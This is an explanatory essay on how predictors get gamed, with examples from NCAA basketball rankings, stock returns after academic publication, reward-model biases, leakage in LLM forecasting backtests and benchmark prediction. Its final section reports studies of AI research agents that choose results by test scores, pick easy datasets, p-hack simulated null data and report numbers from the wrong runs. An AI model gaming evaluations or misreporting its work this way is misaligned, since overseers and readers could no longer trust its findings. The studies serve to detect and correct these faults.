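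The NCAA denies that running up the score improves a team's NET ranking. *How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?* (McGuire, 2025), its official explanation, says that NET measures efficiency, not scoring margin. But in a game with a fixed number of possessions, a larger margin means a higher net efficiency, so this distinction does little to support the denial. A better defence is that one game has little effect on a whole season, as an NCAA official told The Next (2025), which covers women's basketball.

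The effect depends on how often a team runs up the score. Over 32 games of 70 possessions each, one late basket adds about 0.1 points per 100 possessions to a team's unadjusted efficiency. On3's *How the NCAA's analytic formulas allow college basketball teams to game the system*, written after a dispute over a late basket in February 2026, rightly calls such gains tiny. But a team that wins ten games by 10 points more than it needed to adds about 4.5 points per 100 possessions, which could matter for a borderline team.

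The evidence that teams do this is mostly anecdotal. In women's basketball, Colorado rose from 65th to 57th in the NET rankings the day after beating Arizona State by 35 points in 2025, and Seton Hall fell from 57th to 71st after losing by 60. These changes suggest that margins matter, though other teams' results also affect the rankings. Coaches respond differently. Baylor's coach rested her starters for nearly all of the last quarter of a game and let a 38-point lead shrink to 22. Columbia's coach said that any coach who claimed not to think about NET would be lying, especially one whose team was on the borderline.

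Rivals have also accused whole leagues of manipulating NET. In the 2023–24 season Clemson's coach, Brad Brownell, complained that teams in the Big 12 league were playing very weak opponents and winning by 40 or 50 points. He said six Big 12 teams were in NET's top 50 despite non-league schedules that ranked 250th or lower, while his own league had no such teams (On3, *Clemson coach Brad Brownell frustrated Big 12 was able to 'manipulate' NET rankings*). But a column reposted on Oklahoma Hoops points out that the Big 12 had done just as well a year earlier, when its non-league schedule was among the hardest. Four teams joined between the two seasons, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the league ranked high mostly because its teams were good.

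The women's game adopted NET two seasons after the men's, which allows a stronger test. If NET encourages running up the score, we would expect men's teams with big leads to have started keeping their best players on court longer in 2018–19, but not women's teams. The effect should also be largest for teams on the borderline.

The committees now also receive Wins Above Bubble, the kind of comparison with a borderline team that Wieland prefers. It ignores winning margins, so running up the score can't raise it. According to The Next, NET was still the only computer ranking the NCAA gave the women's committee in March 2025, but McGuire's list of the women's criteria now includes Wins Above Bubble. Beard (2026) reports in *March Madness is bigger for 2027* that both tournaments will grow from 68 teams to 76 at the end of the 2026–27 season. That moves the borderline down the rankings, so the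 teams with the most to gain from climbing a few places will be ranked lower than before.

### Stock returns after publication

Investors can make a predictor fail without altering its inputs. Suppose a paper shows that shares in companies with low debt earn unusually high returns. Investors who read it buy those shares, which raises the price and lowers the return that later buyers can expect, even though the companies' debts haven't changed.

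A predictor can also fail because it never worked and only fitted the original sample by luck. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, use timing to separate this explanation from the effect of investors trading on the predictor. They studied 97 published predictors. Compared with the original sample period, average returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

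Any returns that came from luck in the original sample should disappear as soon as that sample ends, before publication. Most investors can't respond to a predictor until they have heard of it, but a few may have seen early drafts. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% drop before publication as an upper limit on the effect of choosing predictors by chance. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to trading by people who had learned of the research. McLean told Fortune (2012) that "investors learn from the paper and begin to trade on that strategy".

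An earlier draft by McLean and Pontiff (2013) gave a different split.

| Version | Predictors | Fall before publication | Fall after publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of May 2013 | 82 | about 10% | about 35% | 25 points |
| Later version | 97 | 26% | 58% | 32 points |

Both falls are relative to the original sample. The estimated effect of luck was not statistically different from zero in the draft, and it more than doubled in the later version. The estimated effect of investors' response changed much less.

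Two other patterns suggest that investors responded to publication, and luck would not produce either. Returns fell less in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where it is harder for investors to exploit a predictor. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2013) also reports that after publication a predictor's returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors, as they would if the same investors were trading on all of them.

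Researchers have since disputed how much of the fall was due to publication. Returns on the accounting ratios that Chen and colleagues mined without any theory fell about as much as returns on published predictors, although no journal had published those ratios. Markets may have become more efficient as computing and trading became cheaper. But many of the mined ratios resembled published ones, so investors who traded on the published versions would have reduced returns on the mined ones too. In 2020 Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller reported that, of 39 national stock markets, only the United States had a reliable decline after publication. That is hard to explain by luck in the original samples, but it also means publication doesn't always lower a predictor's returns.

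Other modellers can copy the three-period comparison. A lender could score applicants with a new model for six months before using it or telling anyone about it. A drop in accuracy during those months would point to overfitting or a change in the applicants, and a further drop after the launch would suggest people were responding to the model.

### What a modeller can do about it

The most obvious remedy is to drop inputs that are easy to alter, such as the bank balance. This protects the model but discards any useful information the input still carries. Suppose the true balances have a variance of 1, and the amounts people add are unrelated to their true balances and also have a variance of 1. The altered balance still accounts for half as much of the variation in the outcome as the true balance did. Halving its coefficient keeps that information and gives people less reason to alter the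 balance. Dropping the balance also shifts weight to the remaining inputs, which gives people more reason to alter those. A close substitute may also stay in the model, as efficiency did when the NCAA dropped the capped margin.

Secrecy makes it harder for people to know what to alter, but it may not last. Journalists had been working out the RPI calculation for years, so The Duke Chronicle's *RPI* (2001) could set out its three parts, although Sports Illustrated's *A Madness to the Method* still described it as a top-secret formula in 2003. Coaches also try to improve their teams' NET rankings without knowing the full formula. Seton Hall's coach complained that nobody could tell him whether a scoring margin stops counting at 25 points. Secrecy also prevents honest people from learning how to improve and outsiders from checking the model for mistakes. Feldman (2026), in *The Science and Mythology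 of Sports Rankings*, lists transparency and resistance to manipulation among 25 qualities that might be desirable in a ranking, and accepts that no system will do perfectly on all of them.

Frequent refitting can help a model adapt to altered inputs, but people then respond to each new version. In the example of company accounts, the coefficient from clean data is 3, and companies respond to it by tripling their figures. Refitting on those figures gives a coefficient of 1. Companies then inflate their figures by only two-thirds, so the next refit gives 1.8, and the one after that 1.36. The coefficient eventually settles at 1.5, the value that Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure gives at once, but the early predictions are badly wrong. The first are three times the true value, and the second are 44% too low. Each refit also needs new outcomes, and a lender may wait years to learn who defaults.

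An experiment is the only one of these remedies that can show whether people are gaming the model or improving. The lender could tell a random half of its applicants that regular saving will count in their favour, then compare savings and defaults in the two groups a few months later. If savings rise and defaults fall, the lender should keep the input and advertise it. If savings rise and defaults don't change, applicants are probably just gaming the model. The result also indicates how easily people can alter the input, information that Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure requires. They credit Daniel Björkegren and colleagues with testing a similar method in a real experiment.

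The main drawbacks of an experiment are the time it takes and the number of people it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations in the outcome, the lender would need about 390 people in each group, and many more for a rare outcome such as default. It would also have to lend to some people it would normally refuse, to find out whether they repay. A short trial may miss tricks that people take years to discover.

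## Reward models, language-model forecasts and automated research

A language model in training gets a score for every answer, unlike loan applicants, who can only guess what a lender's model rewards. The score often comes from a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like the answer. Developers keep adjusting the language model towards higher scores, so a mistake in the reward model soon affects the answers. Such mistakes are also harder to find than in a lender's model, because a neural network that reads raw text learns which features of the text to use, so there is no list of columns to audit.

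### Reward models that favour long answers

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. The model gives each answer a score s, and training fits the scores to the recorded choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Preferred answers tend to be longer and more neatly formatted. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that training a reward model on these preferences does not make it separate such traits from accuracy or relevance.

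Length usually correlates with people's choices because both depend on the writer's knowledge. A writer who knows a subject well tends to write more and get more right. The correlation breaks down once training rewards length, because the language model can then add words without adding content.

A reward model can learn to favor agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, in a different way. If the people comparing answers preferred the ones that agreed with them, agreement did cause their choices. The reward model has then learned its target correctly, and the fault is label bias in the recorded preferences. Held-out preferences from the same people reveal neither this problem nor the previous one.

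Testers look for these inputs by changing one trait of an answer while keeping its content. *DynaCF* (2026) removes traits such as formatting or wordiness from the preferred answer, then measures how much that answer's scoring lead over the rejected one changes and whether the preference flips. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2. If making the preferred answer less wordy lowers its score to 1.0, its lead goes from 0.8 to −0.2, and its predicted chance of being chosen over the other answer falls from 69% to 45%.

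A rewrite may change more than the intended trait, for example by also correcting a spelling mistake. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RATE, a method that rewrites each answer twice, once to change the trait and once to change it back. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels the side effects they share.

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, trains a reward model without needing a list of misleading traits. A language model first names the qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model trains on each pair with the better version marked as preferred. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model learns not to score an answer higher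 for being longer.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning. It also did better on reWordBench, which rewords test cases without changing their meaning. But the method relies on a language model to identify the right qualities, and if that model labels flattery as politeness, Crome will train the same error into the reward model.

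*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates causal from non-causal information inside the network. On mathematics problems, the average reward hardly varied with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. The test used only preferred answers, which probably differ less in quality than answers in general, so a similar average reward at every length is a reasonable goal in this test.

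Removing all reward for length would be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which scores rose with length when the extra words carried information, and in which a simple length penalty made language models perform worse. The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias redirects training pressure to others. In one study it cites, training a language model to exploit only length or only sycophancy also increased the other. Developers should therefore measure the other traits again after correcting one.

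### Forecasting events that have already happened

The best test of whether a language model can forecast is to ask it about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often ask about past events as if the date were earlier, which is called backtesting. The main danger is leakage of the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen through the choice of questions, the search results and the training data.

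Testers can use only questions with known answers, and this restriction can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the test is in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes would not be known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which they could already confirm every possible answer.

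Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a different bias, because news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and testers try to block later information with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions with known answers and 38,879 pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date, and for 41% a page gave the answer directly. Later information gets through because websites update old pages, show new headlines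 beside old articles and sometimes display the wrong date. An omission can also leak the answer. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war shows that none began before 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A language model scored 0.24 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. It scored 0.11 with pages that gave or strongly suggested the answer. The effect on a typical backtest would be smaller, because all 93 questions in the comparison had a page that gave the answer, and the model saw the leaky pages without the clean ones.

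Stricter filters reduce leaks but do not eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) filters results by the dates of the events they describe. Of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained later facts. If leaks occur independently, a system that reads 50 results per question has about an even chance of seeing at least one. Some of the leaked facts will be irrelevant to the question.

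Frozen copies of web pages exclude later edits, but a modern search engine may still rank them using later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

A model may also have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore that information is not enough. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They compared questions settled before the models' training data ended with questions settled afterwards. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy. About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

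Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model knows more about the period near the end of its training data, so it should forecast events close to that date better than later ones. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so no answer could have leaked. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. The remaining gaps that Li and colleagues found were not much larger, averaging 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length.

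Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The two were about equally accurate on later questions, so harder questions probably do not explain the gap. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent background knowledge, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of leakage.

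Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a backtest. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. Zhang and Stadie show that this reduces the Brier score, which measures forecast error, by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, if the forecast without the leak is 30% and the event happens, the score is 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, lowers the score by three-quarters, to 0.12.

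Zhang and Stadie separate leakage from recent knowledge by looking for a sudden change in accuracy at the date when the training data end, since background knowledge should fade gradually. They checked this with two copies of a model trained on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The jump was 0.052 for the copy trained with the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. Among recent models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump, of 0.078. The tests of the other models could have missed leaks, in some cases as large as 0.1.

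*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting the reasons for a forecast into separate claims, dating each one, and using only those that pass the date check. This removes leaks that appear in the text, but a language model weighing the remaining claims may still be influenced by an outcome it learned in training. Using only events from after the model's release is safer, and recording the forecasts before the events happen is safest.

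### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

Benchmarks for language models can contain thousands of questions, which makes them expensive to run. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 carefully chosen questions are enough to estimate accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions. Here each question is a candidate input, the full score is the target, and the cases are older models already scored on the whole test. A model's success on a question correlates with its full score mainly because both depend on the model's ability.

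*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with each method allowed 50 questions per new model. In one test, the new models were drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones. In the other, the old models were the weakest half of the pool and the new ones were the best 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

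| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Choosing the best-fitting of 10,000 question sets lowered the error by only 0.2 points compared with a single random set, so most of the gain on similar models came from the regression. The regression also caused the failure on stronger models. Cross-validation on the old models could not have revealed this, because all of them were weak. GP-IRT, which estimates the difficulty of each question, lost its advantage over a simple average but did not fail badly.

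Shrinkage probably explains part of the failure. Suppose the old models' true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sample of 50 questions adds random error with a standard deviation of 7. The sample score has a reliability of about 0.67, so a regression moves it a third of the way back to 50%. This improves the estimate for an ordinary model, but the regression predicts only 70% for a new model that scores 80% on both the sample and the full test. The extremal form of Goodhart's law may also contribute, because questions that separated weak models may not separate strong ones, which answer nearly all of them correctly.

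Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the simple average on stronger models. It uses the old models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, and then corrects for a sample that is unusually easy or hard:

estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the sample)

Here n is the number of sampled questions and N the total. If the sample seems 4 points easier than the rest, the estimate falls by nearly 4 points. Poor predictions make this correction less useful, but the estimate still approaches the true score as the sample grows. The benefit is modest, since for stronger models a simple average over 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50 questions.

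More recent work is divided. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* finds that small sets of chosen questions often rank models no more consistently than random ones. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects questions from their text alone, which avoids fitting the choice to old models. However, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of questions matters less than the method of turning answers into an estimate.

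Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) are more hopeful in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They predict a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others, with an error of about 4.6 points, and estimate how far to trust each prediction. Five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's public scores to within 3.93 points. But this is a different task, and the errors were not measured only on models stronger than all earlier ones, so the results do not answer the main objection.

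### AI agents that carry out research

An AI agent that carries out research can choose which data and method to use and which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. The researchers invented a task, deciding whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have learned the answers in training.

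Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A system without access to those labels should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system had used the test labels in training. A few scores exceeded the limit, but in those runs the system had used only part of the data or generated its own, and the final paper did not always disclose this.

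The way the systems chose which result to report was a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would still have picked the same experiment, but both systems favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the training and validation scores were poor. Because the test scores influenced which result the systems reported, the reported score was partly due to luck.

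The choice of datasets was also poor. When The AI Scientist v2 had access to the best previous scores, 47% of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

Newer agents also select by results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The rate at which the agents reported a statistically significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Someone who reported the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and 76 to reach 98%. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this kind of search, so the rates may be lower for a precisely specified analysis.

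An agent's search is easier to study than a person's because researchers can run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate

λ = (how often it chooses the analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If there is no real effect, a test chosen in advance gives a p-value below 0.03 in 3% of samples. If λ is 2, that share doubles to 6% among reported results, so a reported p-value of 0.03 should count as 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. The correction requires many runs and a stable way of choosing by the agent.

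The agents' own precautions were less reliable. Some adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but the data had already influenced which tests they counted. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search but still chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

Agents also draw conclusions from weak experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the agents' submissions and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, and they presented negative results from too little data as real findings. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added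 caveats instead of changing the design.

These faults are hard to detect from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, and it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems, and none of the 135 submissions met all its conditions. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond fabrication* that only 21 passed the integrity check. They examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The checks for leaked test data almost never found a problem.

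Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test, since it accepted at least 87% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks whether the surrounding text matches the number's source. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it approved, but it approved only about a quarter of all claims, and reviewers could trace most of the others. A claim that fails this check therefore needs human review before anyone treats it as false.
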